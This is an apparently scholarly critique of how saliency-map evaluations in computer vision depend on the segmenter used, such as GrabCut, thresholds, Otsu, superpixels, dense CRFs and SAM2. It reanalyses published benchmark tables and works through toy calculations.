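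Mahendran and Vedaldi also used 98 segmented photographs to validate their design choices. They don't state whether these are among the 4,276, but they would make up only 2.3% of that set. One choice affected only DeSaliNet. AlexNet contains normalisation layers, and there are two ways to send the signal back through them. For this test, they picked the one that gave DeSaliNet a slightly higher IoU, but the DeSaliNet pictures elsewhere in the paper use the other. If anything, this should have helped DeSaliNet a little.

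The blob went through GrabCut like any other map. The paper doesn't give its width or explain how they chose it.

| Method | Network | Pixel accuracy / IoU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SaliNet | AlexNet | 82.82 / 57.07 |
| SaliNet | VGG-16 | 82.45 / 56.33 |
| DeSaliNet | AlexNet | 82.31 / 55.57 |
| DeSaliNet | VGG-16 | 83.29 / 56.25 |
| DeConvNet | AlexNet | 75.85 / 48.26 |
| DeConvNet | VGG-16 | 76.52 / 48.16 |
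| Gaussian blob | none | 78.97 / 46.27 |
| Guillaumin's full system | none | 84.4 / 57.3 |
| Guillaumin's own baseline | none | 73.4 / 24.0 |

SaliNet on AlexNet comes within 0.3 points of Guillaumin's full system on IoU and within 1.6 points on pixel accuracy. This is impressive because the full system learned from hand-drawn masks from Pascal VOC and boxes around the objects in 60,000 ImageNet photographs, whereas AlexNet and VGG-16 had learned from class labels alone. The comparison assumes that both papers compute IoU for the object only, as Guillaumin and colleagues do. Mahendran and Vedaldi report "mean" IoU without a formula, so they could mean the average over object and background, but they place the two sets of numbers side by side, which suggests that they don't.

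SaliNet beats DeSaliNet by 1.50 points of IoU on AlexNet and by 0.08 on VGG-16. The paper gives no error bars. If the per-image difference between the two methods had a standard deviation of 20 points, which is a guess, the standard error over 4,276 images would be about 0.3 points. The AlexNet gap would then be too large to attribute to the choice of photographs, and the VGG-16 gap would be too small to separate the methods. DeSaliNet is ahead by 0.84 points in pixel accuracy on VGG-16.

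Mahendran and Vedaldi also remark that VGG-16 did no better than AlexNet. This holds for SaliNet, but DeSaliNet scored 0.98 points higher in pixel accuracy and 0.68 points higher in IoU with VGG-16 than with AlexNet.

### The blob against DeConvNet

Mahendran and Vedaldi write that DeConvNet did not perform better than the Gaussian baseline, and they take this as confirmation that DeConvNet doesn't select the object. The first claim holds for pixel accuracy, where the baseline scores 3.1 points higher than DeConvNet's maps for AlexNet and 2.5 points higher than its maps for VGG-16. It doesn't hold for IoU, where the baseline scores 2.0 and 1.9 points lower.

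A difference in mask size could produce this split. In a 100-pixel image with a 30-pixel object, a mask that covers 18 object pixels and 9 background pixels has a pixel accuracy of 79% and an IoU of 18/39, or 46%. A larger mask that covers 23 object pixels and 18 background pixels has a pixel accuracy of 75% and an IoU of 23/48, or 48%. These scores nearly match those of the blob and DeConvNet, respectively.

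In general, enlarging a mask raises pixel accuracy only if more than half of the added pixels lie on the object. IoU is more lenient. It rises as soon as the object's share of the added pixels exceeds

$$\frac{\text{IoU}}{1+\text{IoU}}$$

which is about 32% for a mask with an IoU of 46%. In the example, 5 of the 14 extra pixels lie on the object, or 36%, so IoU goes up while pixel accuracy goes down. DeConvNet's maps light up edges all over the photograph, so it would be no surprise if they led to larger masks. Precision and recall would show whether they did, but the paper reports neither.

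The inference from "no better than the blob" to "no selectivity for the object" is also weak. The blob is a good guess because photographers tend to put the object near the middle, so a map can contain some information about the object and still do no better. To show that DeConvNet's maps contain none, one would have to compare them with a map that is also uninformative about location, such as random noise passed through the same GrabCut step, and the table doesn't include one. The pictures in the paper are better evidence that the maps lack selectivity, since the DeConvNet response is nearly uniform over most of them.

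Part of DeConvNet's score may come from a central blob in its own maps. When Mahendran and Vedaldi sent a signal back from a single unit, it faded towards the sides of the unit's receptive field. It still did so after they replaced the network's weights with random ones, so the architecture alone produces the fading. The effect may be weaker in the segmentation test, because the signal there starts from a whole class channel, which can have several positions in a larger photograph.

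The Gaussian blob scores 46.27%, which is 81% of SaliNet's 57.07%, so SaliNet's gradient map adds 10.8 points to what a fixed guess achieves. Someone who saw only the 57.07% would probably think the map contributed far more.

### What GrabCut does for the blob

According to Mahendran and Vedaldi, GrabCut dramatically improves even the weak Gaussian baseline, but their table doesn't include the blob's score without GrabCut, which is needed to check this. The paper's figure of randomly selected examples shows the blob with the mask that GrabCut made from it, and the masks follow the picture in ways the blob cannot. However, a few examples aren't enough to determine how much the average score rose, and the blob's values are graded, so it has no IoU until someone picks a threshold.

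The 24.0% in the bottom row of the table is Guillaumin and colleagues' baseline after GrabCut, which they started from a rectangle in the middle of each photograph. The 22-point gap between 24.0% and 46.3% is therefore a difference between two ways of starting GrabCut from the centre, and doesn't show how much GrabCut improved a centred guess. The gap needs another explanation.

The gap may come from the seeding, because a rectangle can bring much more background into the first foreground colour model than the quantile rule does. It may also come from the implementation. Guillaumin and colleagues report that a bug in the GrabCut code of their earlier paper produced many bad masks. Scored against the cleaned-up ground truth, those masks reach an IoU of 37.3%, compared with 57.3% for the corrected system. The two versions may differ in other ways too, but a fault in the segmenter can evidently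 lower the score by as much as the gap.

A different formula for IoU could also explain part of the difference in scores. If we treat the averages for Guillaumin's baseline, 73.4% pixel accuracy and 24.0% object IoU, as if they came from one image, the background IoU is about 71% and the average of the two IoUs is about 47.5%. If Mahendran and Vedaldi had averaged over both classes, their blob would have no lead on IoU, and SaliNet would be well behind Guillaumin's full system. This reading is less likely, but one line in the paper stating the formula would have ruled it out.

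The best evidence on what GrabCut adds comes from another experiment by Guillaumin and colleagues on the same photographs. They made rough graded masks by averaging outlines copied from similar pictures, matching either whole images or smaller windows. They then scored each mask twice, once after a plain threshold at 0.5 and once after GrabCut.

| Source of the rough mask | Threshold only, accuracy / IoU (%) | With GrabCut, accuracy / IoU (%) |
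|---|---|---|
| Similar whole images | 72.7 / 21.4 | 75.8 / 29.0 |
| Similar windows, placed at random | 72.1 / 23.9 | 78.5 / 40.0 |
| Similar windows, placed where an object is likely | 79.2 / 42.1 | 82.5 / 52.0 |

GrabCut added between 8 and 16 points of IoU. If the blob gained as much, it would score roughly 30% to 39% without GrabCut, which would fit the word "dramatically" reasonably well. The estimate is rough because Guillaumin's version of GrabCut has an extra term that keeps the result close to the rough mask, and because the gain depends on the starting point. A tester could easily measure the blob's score without GrabCut by picking one threshold on the 98 validation images, which turns the blob into a fixed disc, and scoring that disc against all 4,276 masks.

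### How a sharp map could leave a hole

Mahendran and Vedaldi were surprised that DeSaliNet did no better than SaliNet, even though its maps are much sharper. They suggest that GrabCut works better with a diffuse map than with a sharp one concentrated on the object's boundaries, which may create "holes" in the mask. This is their qualitative impression, and they report no count of holes.

Simonyan's quantile rule could produce a hole. As an extreme case, suppose a 224 by 224 pixel image contains a 100 by 100 pixel object, and the map is bright only along the object's outline. The top 5% of pixels, which are the foreground seeds, then form a band about 6 pixels wide that straddles the outline. Of these 2,509 seeds, about 1,215 lie on the object and 1,294 on the background, so more than half of the foreground colour model is based on background pixels. The rest of the image, including the inside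 of the object, is dim. If the bottom 30%, which are the background seeds, are spread evenly over the dim pixels, about 18% of them lie inside the object.

Even these bad seeds don't produce a hole in a plain object. Suppose the object is brown all over and the background is green. The foreground model is then 48% brown and 52% green, and the background model is 18% brown and 82% green. Colour therefore still favours labelling brown pixels as object and green pixels as background, although less strongly than with good seeds.

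The trouble starts when the inside of the object has a colour that is rare along its outline. Give the brown object a white patch of 40 by 40 pixels in the middle, like the belly of a bird, and suppose that all 1,600 white pixels fall among the background seeds. White then makes up 10.6% of the background model. Suppose also that 50 of the 2,509 object seeds are white, or 2%. If each model has a white cluster with the same mean and spread, only these shares matter, and labelling a white pixel as background is cheaper by

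$$g = \ln\frac{10.6}{2} \approx 1.67$$

In a diffuse map that peaks in the middle of the object, by contrast, the brightest 2,509 pixels form a disc with a radius of 28 pixels, which covers nearly all of the patch. White makes up 64% of the foreground model and none of the background model, unless the real background also contains white. The colour term then favours labelling the patch as object, so no hole appears.

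### When the hole survives

With the outline map, the colour term favours a hole in the white patch, but GrabCut also charges for the hole's border. Let the hole be a square of side $s$, let $g$ be the colour-term gain per pixel from labelling it as background, and let $b$ be the border penalty per pixel of outline. The hole gains $g$ on each of its $s^2$ pixels and costs $b$ on each of its $4s$ border links. It survives if the gain is larger than the cost:

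$$g s^2 > 4 s b \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad s > \frac{4b}{g}$$

The gain from keeping a hole grows with its area, while the penalty grows only with its perimeter, so large holes remain and small ones close. This holds only if the tester uses the seeds just to fit the colour models, as in Simonyan's procedure. If the tester fixes the dim pixels as hard background, holes of any size remain.

For $b$, take the neighbour penalty of Rother and colleagues, $50\,e^{-\beta d^2}$, where $d$ is the colour difference across the border, again with $\beta = 0.001$. The same white patch can then end up either way:

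- With a strong colour border, where neighbours across the border differ by 60 in one channel, the penalty is $50\,e^{-3.6} \approx 1.37$ per pixel. Any hole wider than 3.3 pixels survives. For the patch of 40 by 40 pixels, the colour gain is about 2,670 and the border costs only 219, so the mask has a hole.
- With a weak border, where the white shades into brown over several pixels and neighbours differ by only 20, the penalty is $50\,e^{-0.4} \approx 33.5$ per pixel. A hole has to be wider than 80 pixels to survive. The border now costs about 5,360, twice the colour gain, so GrabCut labels the patch as object.

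These sums leave out diagonal neighbours. Including them, at the lower weight GrabCut gives to diagonal links, multiplies the border penalty by about 2.4. This raises the limits to about 8 and 190 pixels, but the outcome for this patch stays the same in both cases.

Further rounds of GrabCut tend to reinforce the first result. If the patch became a hole, its pixels go into the next background model, and the next foreground model is fitted to the rest of the object, which contains hardly any white. With the numbers above, and no white in the real background, the gain per pixel rises from 1.67 to about 1.86. If GrabCut closed the hole in the first round, white makes up a sixth of the next foreground model, and the colour term now favours the correct label. Keeping only the largest connected region, as Simonyan and colleagues did, doesn't fill the hole, because a mask with a hole is still one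 connected region.

The conjectured mechanism can work, but only in photographs where the object has an inner part with a sharp border and a colour that the seeds along the outline miss. The resulting holes in the mask could matter even if they were uncommon. The hole in the example lowers the IoU of an otherwise perfect mask from 100% to 84%. If one photograph in ten had a hole like this, the average IoU would fall by 1.6 points, about as much as DeSaliNet trails SaliNet on AlexNet.

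### Other explanations for the near-tie

The scores only partly support the conjecture. A hole consists entirely of object pixels, so it lowers both pixel accuracy and IoU. On AlexNet, DeSaliNet is behind SaliNet on both. On VGG-16, it has higher pixel accuracy and almost the same IoU, which looks more like the effect of a tighter outline than of holes. The mask could still have holes if the better outline makes up for them. The blob is the most diffuse map and has the lowest IoU, so being diffuse is not enough to score well. A fair test of sharpness needs two maps that mark the same region and differ only in sharpness, and the experiment doesn't include such a pair.

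The two methods may also tie because their maps contain much the same information about location. Both use the record of active ReLUs and the pooling switches, which store the position of the largest value in each small neighbourhood. Mahendran and Vedaldi themselves argue that these records dominate the result, since the maps barely change when the signal starts from a different class. DeSaliNet's maps would then look better to a person without giving GrabCut any new information about where the object is. Comparing the seeds would help to test this. If the object seeds from the two maps fall on nearly the same parts of each photograph, sharpness has little to do with the tie. If DeSaliNet's seeds lie along the edges while SaliNet's cover the interior, the hole explanation becomes more plausible.

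GrabCut may also limit the scores, since a graph cut often gives the same mask for different seeds inside the object. To find the limit, the tester can run the same GrabCut code with the same number of seeds, drawn at random from the ground-truth masks. If these seeds reach an IoU of only about 60%, SaliNet and DeSaliNet are both close to the limit and could hardly have scored differently. If they reach 80%, a better map had plenty of room to score higher.

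The settings could have favoured SaliNet as well. Simonyan and colleagues chose their quantiles for gradient maps, which SaliNet produces. A map with thin bright lines may need a different share of seeds, since using 5% of the image as seeds can include many pixels beside the lines. Mahendran and Vedaldi say they improved on Simonyan's setup and validated their choices on the 98 images, but they don't report separate quantiles for each method. If DeSaliNet scored higher once each method had its own quantiles, tuned on the same 98 images, the tie would be due to the seeding rule, not GrabCut itself.

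Two further checks can test the claim about diffuse maps. One is to fill every enclosed hole in both methods' masks and score them again. If holes lowered DeSaliNet's score, its IoU should rise clearly more than SaliNet's. Filling lowers the score for objects with real holes, such as the handle of a mug, but it does so for both methods. The other check is to blur DeSaliNet's maps by a few pixels before choosing the seeds. The blur adds no information about the photograph, so any gain comes from how GrabCut and the seeding rule handle a smoother map. If the score rises after blurring but not after filling the holes, the more likely cause is the background colour that edge seeds bring into the foreground model.

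## Other segmenters and the maps they favour

Instead of using GrabCut to turn a saliency map into an object mask, many testers apply a plain threshold. Others average the map over patches of similar colour, or pass a few bright pixels to a trained segmentation network. Each method uses a different property of the map, so the ranking of two saliency methods can reverse when the tester changes the segmenter.

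### Two maps on a small grid

An image of 8 by 8 pixels is enough to show this. The middle 4 by 4 pixels are the object. Two made-up maps, one sharp and one diffuse, each give a single value to every ring of pixels:

| Part of the image | Pixels | Sharp map | Diffuse map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the object | 4 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Rim of the object | 12 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Background next to the object | 20 | 0 | 0.4 |
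| Outer frame | 28 | 0 | 0 |

Both maps rank every object pixel above every background pixel, so for each of them some threshold gives a perfect mask. The usual rules don't always find it:

| Segmenter | Sharp map, IoU | Diffuse map, IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold at 0.5 | 75% | 100% |
| Threshold at the mean (0.21 and 0.32) | 100% | 44% |
| Threshold at twice the mean (0.41 and 0.64) | 75% | 100% |
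| Otsu's threshold | 75% | 44% |
| Average over blocks of 2 by 2, then 0.5 | 100% | 100% |

The diffuse map scores higher with the fixed threshold and with twice the mean. The sharp map scores higher with the mean and with Otsu's method, and the two maps tie with the blocks. Real maps take many more values, so their scores change less abruptly.

### Fixed thresholds

On a map rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a threshold of 0.5 keeps the pixels at or above the midpoint of the range. This suits a map with similarly high values across the object. A single extremely high pixel, however, can push the other pixels below the threshold and leave the mask almost empty, just as it can leave a map without object seeds.

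Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, measured the effect on 500 photographs of skin lesions, with a classifier that had learned to tell melanomas from other lesions. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the photograph, and SmoothGrad averages such maps over noisy copies. LIME hides patches of the photograph and fits a linear model to the changes in the output. XRAI builds on Integrated Gradients but scores whole regions. Five of the seven methods tested show the pattern:

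| Method | IoU at 0.3 | IoU at 0.5 | IoU at 0.7 | Area under the IoU curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.2784 | 0.2331 | 0.1483 | 0.1844 |
| LIME | 0.1565 | 0.1565 | 0.1565 | 0.1409 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.1980 | 0.1095 | 0.0536 | 0.1172 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.1856 | 0.1266 | 0.0671 | 0.1146 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.0904 | 0.0422 | 0.0200 | 0.0606 |

LIME ranks fourth at a threshold of 0.3, second at 0.5 and first at 0.7, although its score stays the same to four decimals. The other maps lose area as the threshold rises. Aksoy attributes LIME's constant score to its use of patches, but a patch map with graded values would also lose patches at higher thresholds. The constant score suggests that the LIME maps held only two values, in which case any threshold between them gives the same mask.

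Object size also matters. Grad-CAM's area under the curve was 0.046 on the smallest third of lesions, against 0.171 on the largest lesions. Its coarse grid is a likely reason, since a bright patch that fits a large lesion extends far beyond a small one.

### Thresholds taken from the map

A threshold at the map's mean adapts to each map, so stretching the map or adding a constant to it changes neither the mask nor the score. The size of the mask depends on how skewed the values are. If a few pixels hold most of the saliency, the mean is low and only a small part of the image exceeds it. If the values spread evenly around the mean, the mask covers about half of the image, whatever the size of the object. The flat map from the seeding example, which is 1 at the centre and 0.5 at the corners, gives a disc that covers 46% of the image. Such a map scores well on large objects and badly on small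 ones.

Using twice the mean as the threshold gives smaller masks but makes the rule sensitive to constants added to the map. The flat map has a mean of about 0.73, so the threshold is about 1.46 and the mask is empty. Stretching the same map to run from 0 to 1 makes the rule select about 530 of the 50,176 pixels.

Otsu's method tries every possible threshold and keeps the one that maximises

$$w_0 w_1 (\mu_1 - \mu_0)^2$$

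where $w_0$ and $w_1$ are the shares of pixels below and above the threshold, and $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are their mean values. It favours maps whose values form two clear groups, one for the object and one for the background. It takes no account of where the pixels lie.

*Segment What It Can Draw* (2026), which segments skin lesions, describes saliency maps with three levels, one for the lesion, one for saliency that spills over around it and one for the background. It warns that a two-class threshold may merge the first two when the lesion is small. A calculation confirms this. Suppose the lesion has a value of 1, the background has a value of 0, and the spill-over covers 10% of the image with a value of 0.3. If the lesion also covers 10%, isolating it scores 0.084 on Otsu's criterion and including the spill-over scores 0.068, so Otsu's method produces the correct mask. If the lesion covers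 only 1%, the scores are 0.009 and 0.013, so the method includes the spill-over and produces a mask eleven times the size of the lesion. *Segment What It Can Draw* therefore computes two thresholds and keeps only the top level when it is clearly separate.

Some evidence favours Otsu's method. *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?* (2026) compared it with two fixed thresholds and a clustering rule on six benchmarks and found it the most robust. But the inputs were masks that image generators had drawn on request, and these are nearly black and white before any thresholding. *No Masks Needed* (2025) applies Otsu's method to Integrated Gradients maps as the simplest option, and judges the relevance maps insufficient for accurate masks without further processing.

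### Sweeping the threshold

The tester can also try every threshold instead of choosing one. Average precision does this, and it depends only on the order of the pixels. Both maps on the small grid order the pixels perfectly, so both score 100%. A map that ranks the pixels well scores well even if its values are badly scaled, and a sharp map and a diffuse one get the same score if they rank the pixels in the same order.

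Aksoy instead averages IoU over 19 thresholds between 0.05 and 0.95, and calls the result threshold-free. This average still depends on the map's values, so squaring every value would change it without changing the order of the pixels. On the small grid, the sharp map averages about 82% and the diffuse one 58%, because the diffuse map gives the right mask only for thresholds between 0.4 and 0.7.

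Aksoy also integrates IoU over a range of width 0.9 without dividing by 0.9, so LIME, whose IoU is 0.1565 at every threshold, scores 0.1409. The reported 10% shortfall is therefore an effect of the formula, and it doesn't change the order of the methods. Aksoy's headline swing of more than 200 percentage points overstates the change because it compares the area under the curve with a very small IoU. The IoU of Integrated Gradients itself falls from 0.09 to 0.02.

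A sweep can also be used to pick the best threshold for each image. *Bridging visual saliency and large language models for explainable deep learning* (2026) does this for brain tumours by choosing the percentile that maximises the Dice score against the ground-truth mask. The chosen percentiles ranged from 71 to 96, depending on the tumour. This in effect gives the segmenter the tumour's size, which no threshold rule could work out from the map. Even with this help, the mean IoU was 0.259 for Grad-CAM++, 0.157 for Grad-CAM and 0.155 for Score-CAM. These are upper limits for one percentile per image, and a threshold chosen without the ground truth would score lower.

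Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia (2026), in *Unpacking the Evaluators*, compared thresholded and continuous scores more systematically. They varied the share of pixels kept from 1% to 100% and tracked how each score changed. Overlap scores such as IoU were more stable for compact maps than for diffuse ones, whose faint parts are cut off by a threshold. They also ranked pairings of a saliency method with a form of ground truth (region, boundary, box or point), once with continuous scores and once with thresholded ones. Kendall's τ between the two rankings, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones, was 0.67 on simple synthetic images but −0.17 on chest scans. Because the rankings are of pairings rather than saliency methods alone, they show that the two kinds of score disagree but not which methods each kind favours.

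### Forty-one models and three ways to cut

The largest comparison of segmenters comes from a neighbouring field. Borji, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Salient Object Detection*, ran 41 models on seven sets of photographs. The models predict which objects in a picture stand out to people, or where people look. They start from the image alone and do not explain a classifier, so their scores have no bearing on faithfulness. The step from a graded map to a mask is the same, however, and it went through three segmenters:

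- A fixed threshold, swept over all values, with the best score along the curve.
- An adaptive threshold at twice the map's mean.
- SaliencyCut, which makes a first mask with a loose threshold and then refines it with repeated rounds of GrabCut.

The score is the F-measure, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ and gives more weight to precision:

$$F = \frac{1.3\,PR}{0.3\,P + R}$$

One of the maps, the average annotation map, does not depend on the individual picture. It is the mean of all ground-truth masks in a set and is usually brightest near the centre. The table gives F-measures on MSRA10K, a set of 10,000 photographs, and ranks based on the average over six of the seven sets.

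| Model | Swept | Twice the mean | SaliencyCut | Rank under each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRFI | 0.881 | 0.838 | 0.905 | 1, 2, 2 |
| DSR | 0.835 | 0.824 | 0.833 | 6, 3, 21 |
| FES | 0.717 | 0.753 | 0.534 | 18, 12, 34 |
| SWD | 0.689 | 0.705 | 0.871 | 22, 22, 4 |
| GB | 0.688 | 0.737 | 0.837 | 23, 17, 5 |
| Average annotation map | 0.580 | 0.692 | 0.779 | 30, 25, 22 |

SWD and GB rise from the middle of the ranking to fourth and fifth place under SaliencyCut, while FES drops to 34th. DSR's score on MSRA10K hardly changes, but it falls fifteen places because other maps gain so much. DRFI, the best model under the swept threshold, stays near the top throughout. The choice of segmenter apparently affects the ranking of middling maps but not that of very good ones.

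Replacing the swept threshold with SaliencyCut raises the average annotation map's score on MSRA10K by 0.199, compared with 0.024 for DRFI. On ECSSD, it reduces DRFI's lead from 0.190 to 0.045, so GrabCut removes most of the gap between the best model and a map that is the same for every photograph. On SED2, where many pictures have two objects near opposite borders, the average annotation map reaches only 0.640 even with SaliencyCut. DRFI's score there falls from 0.831 to 0.702 because SaliencyCut by default returns only the most dominant object.

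Borji and colleagues don't explain the rank changes. The changes seem to fit Mahendran and Vedaldi's suggestion that GrabCut works better with diffuse maps, but the maps' overall brightness could also explain them. The benchmark also reports the mean absolute error, which is the average difference per pixel between the map and the ground-truth mask. SWD and GB rank 34th and 24th on this measure, as one would expect of maps that are bright over much of the background. FES and DSR rank 8th and 2nd, so their backgrounds are probably dark. SaliencyCut's loose threshold turns a bright map into a large first mask that can then be trimmed, but a dark map may leave too little to start from. The result for SR, a model that predicts where people look, supports this explanation. Its F-measure on MSRA10K falls from 0.473 to 0.001, probably because almost nothing passed the first threshold. Nobody has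 tested the explanation, which could be done by rescaling each map so that the first mask always covers the same share of the image.

### Averaging over superpixels

A superpixel is a small connected patch of similar colour. The tester divides the photograph into superpixels, averages the saliency within each one, and keeps the superpixels whose average is above a threshold. The position of the saliency within a superpixel therefore doesn't matter. Sharp maps should gain most, because bright lines along a superpixel raise its average, which can be enough to keep the dim pixels between them.

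The small grid shows this when its blocks of 2 by 2 pixels fit the object exactly, as they do in the table. If the blocks shift by one pixel in both directions, the middle block lies entirely inside the object and the blocks around it straddle the rim. No block of the sharp map then averages more than 0.5, so its mask is empty, while the diffuse map still gets 50%. A sharp map's score therefore depends more than a diffuse map's on whether the superpixels follow the object's outline, which they are least likely to do where object and background have similar colours.

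*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) averages signed saliency values over each segment before taking the absolute value. Positive and negative values in a segment cancel, so a segment with strong saliency of both signs can end up near zero. Taking absolute values first would avoid this but would also count noise of either sign as saliency.

Aksoy's test gives an idea of how much regions can add. XRAI, which starts from Integrated Gradients, reaches an IoU of 0.233 at a threshold of 0.5, compared with 0.042 for plain Integrated Gradients. The two runs may differ in other settings, so the regions may not explain the whole gap. If they explain most of it, a good part of XRAI's first place comes from the photograph's colours, not the classifier. In Borji's benchmark, too, five of the six leading models work on superpixels.

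### Dense conditional random fields

A dense conditional random field resembles GrabCut's graph cut, but it connects every pixel with every other pixel instead of only with its neighbours. The tester turns the map into a probability $P(x_i)$ of each label $x_i$ for each pixel $i$, and looks for the labelling with the lowest cost:

$$E(x) = -\sum_i \log P(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} [x_i \neq x_j] \; w \exp\left( -\frac{\lVert p_i - p_j \rVert^2}{2\theta_p^2} - \frac{\lVert z_i - z_j \rVert^2}{2\theta_z^2} \right)$$

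Here $p_i$ is the position of pixel $i$, $z_i$ is its colour, $w$ sets the strength of the second term, and $\theta_p$ and $\theta_z$ set how far apart two pixels can be in position and colour and still influence each other. The second term is large when two nearby pixels of similar colour get different labels, even if they don't touch. There is usually another term that depends only on position and removes isolated specks. Finding the exact minimum is impractical, so programs approximate it by repeatedly updating the probabilities of all pixels.

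Unlike GrabCut with quantile seeds, this segmenter uses the map's actual value at every pixel. A saliency of 0.9 favours the object label by $\ln(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.2$, while 0.55 favours it by only 0.2. If a map's values stay near 0.5, the colours therefore determine nearly all of the segmentation. A value of exactly 0 or 1 gives one label an infinite penalty, so it acts as a hard seed unless the tester clips the values first.

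The formula implies that a sharp map can do well on a uniformly coloured object. A dim interior pixel with saliency 0.3 favours the background by about 0.85, but many bright rim pixels of the same colour can outweigh that. If the interior differs in colour from the rim, the rim pixels don't have this effect and the interior stays labelled as background. Diffuse maps should do better when the saliency spills onto a background whose colour also appears far from the object, because the dark pixels there help label the spill-over correctly. None of the experiments described here has tested these predictions.

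### Segment Anything with points from the map

Segment Anything (SAM) and its successor SAM2 are networks trained on more than a billion masks. A user marks points as object or background, and the network returns a mask. Once the tester has chosen the points, the network doesn't use the saliency map's values. To score well, a map needs only a bright spot that reliably falls on the object, even if it gets the object's extent wrong. Sharp maps may score worse, because points on an edge can land on the wrong side of it. This is also an inference, since no one has tested matched sharp and diffuse maps with SAM.

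Somani and Prasad (2025), in *Rethinking Explainer Trust*, first compared maps from nine saliency methods directly with ground-truth masks. The classifier was a ResNet-50 with fixed weights, and the photographs came from CUB, Pascal VOC 2012 and USIS10K, a set of underwater scenes. They also fused the maps for each image, giving more weight to maps that agreed with the others and had more concentrated saliency. The last column of the table gives the share of VOC images in which the map's brightest pixel lies on the object.

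| Method | IoU, CUB | IoU, VOC | IoU, USIS10K | Peak on object, VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| Score-CAM | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.94 |
| FasterScore-CAM | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| VarGrad | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Occlusion | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
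| KernelSHAP | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| LIME | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| Fused | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.84 |

The IoU figures come from maps "after suitable thresholding", but the paper doesn't give the thresholds. Fusion has the highest IoU on CUB and VOC. On USIS10K it scores 0.55, behind Grad-CAM++ (0.74), occlusion and Integrated Gradients. The paper recommends fusion in general and doesn't discuss this result. On VOC, the fused map has a higher IoU than Grad-CAM++, but its peak is on the object less often, so a test with a single point might reverse their order. Such a test might also rank KernelSHAP higher on USIS10K, where its IoU of 0.29 is the lowest but its peak is on the object in 90% of the images, against 78% for Integrated Gradients.

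The paper also reports that Grad-CAM covers only 50–60% of the object on VOC. This seems inconsistent with the table, because an IoU of 0.70 requires coverage of at least 70%. IoU can't exceed coverage of the same mask, since its denominator also includes false positives. The two numbers must come from different thresholds or different reference masks. The paper measures coverage against the mask that SAM2 produces, whereas Somani and Prasad's poster defines it against the ground truth.

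For the second part of the test, Somani and Prasad gave SAM2 points from the fused map. They took background points from the lowest 10% of values and foreground points from the "top-85% pixels", which presumably means those above the 85th percentile, since 85% of the image would include most of the background. The resulting masks reached a mean IoU of 78.4% on VOC, close to the 79.4% of DeepLabV3+, a network trained on full masks.

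Somani and Prasad write that this success "hinged on SAM's ability to correct and extend the noisy cues". They also write that the gains are "not due to SAM2 alone", because fused maps beat the best single map by at least 5 points. The two statements are compatible. If both runs used SAM2, the gap shows only that better prompt points lead to better masks. It is still unknown how much of the 78.4% SAM2 would reach with points chosen without a classifier.

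The figures also don't show how much SAM2 improved the fused map. The map's raw IoU on VOC is 0.78 and its score with SAM2 is 78.4%, but the two probably aren't comparable, because the 78.4% refers to the VOC test images and may average over classes. If they were comparable, SAM2 would have added almost nothing, which would contradict the paper's claim of a dramatic improvement. A fair comparison needs both scores on the same images with the same formula.

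An obvious check would be to give the segmenter a single point in the middle of each photograph, or points from a Gaussian blob. Neither the paper nor the poster reports such a run. On photographs with one central object, a point in the middle would often land on the object, so its score could be high. The poster also lists a comparison of SAM2 alone with SAM2 plus saliency points, but gives no result for it.

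### How transformer papers score their maps

Directly thresholding transformer maps goes back to *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020). Their network cuts the photograph into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so the map starts with one value per patch. They smoothly enlarge the map to the size of the image and score it on Guillaumin's 4,276 images. They threshold it at its mean to measure pixel accuracy, and also report mean IoU and average precision.

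*ConceptAttention* (2025) uses the same images and the same threshold. It makes maps from Flux, a text-to-image generator, by finding which patches match a word such as "dog". The method is given the correct class and some background words such as "grass", so the test measures how well the generator locates a named object and doesn't involve a classifier's decision. In the table, LRP and partial LRP pass the class score backwards as shares of relevance, and rollout combines the attention maps of all layers. The DINO maps come from a self-supervised transformer, and the DAAM maps come from another image generator.

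| Map | Pixel accuracy (%) | Mean IoU (%) | Average precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 51.09 | 32.89 | 55.68 |
| Grad-CAM | 64.44 | 40.82 | 71.60 |
| Raw attention | 67.84 | 46.37 | 80.24 |
| Rollout | 73.54 | 55.42 | 84.76 |
| Partial LRP | 76.31 | 57.94 | 84.67 |
| Chefer's method | 79.70 | 61.95 | 86.03 |
| DAAM | 78.47 | 64.56 | 88.79 |
| DINO attention | 81.97 | 69.44 | 86.12 |
| ConceptAttention | 83.07 | 71.04 | 90.45 |

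DINO attention is 4.9 points ahead of DAAM on mean IoU and 2.7 points behind on average precision. DAAM ranks the pixels better, but thresholding its map at the mean gives a worse segmentation. A paper that reported only one of the two scores could therefore favour either method, depending on which score it chose.

The first six rows match in both papers to the second decimal, so *ConceptAttention* probably copied them instead of rerunning the methods. It lists the network as CLIP, which was trained on images and their captions, but Chefer and colleagues describe a transformer trained for classification. The gap between those rows and the newer ones may therefore be due as much to a change of network as to a better saliency method.

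Kurek and colleagues reran the test. Their scores for raw attention and Chefer's method almost exactly match the originals, while those for LRP and rollout differ because of small changes in the code. Since they report the two-class mean IoU, the close match suggests that Chefer and colleagues did too. In that case LRP's scores of 51.09% pixel accuracy and 32.89% mean IoU look very weak, because random noise would score about the same. Noise with a threshold at its mean marks about half of the pixels, which gives 50% pixel accuracy and a two-class mean IoU of 31% to 33% for objects that cover between a quarter and half of the image.

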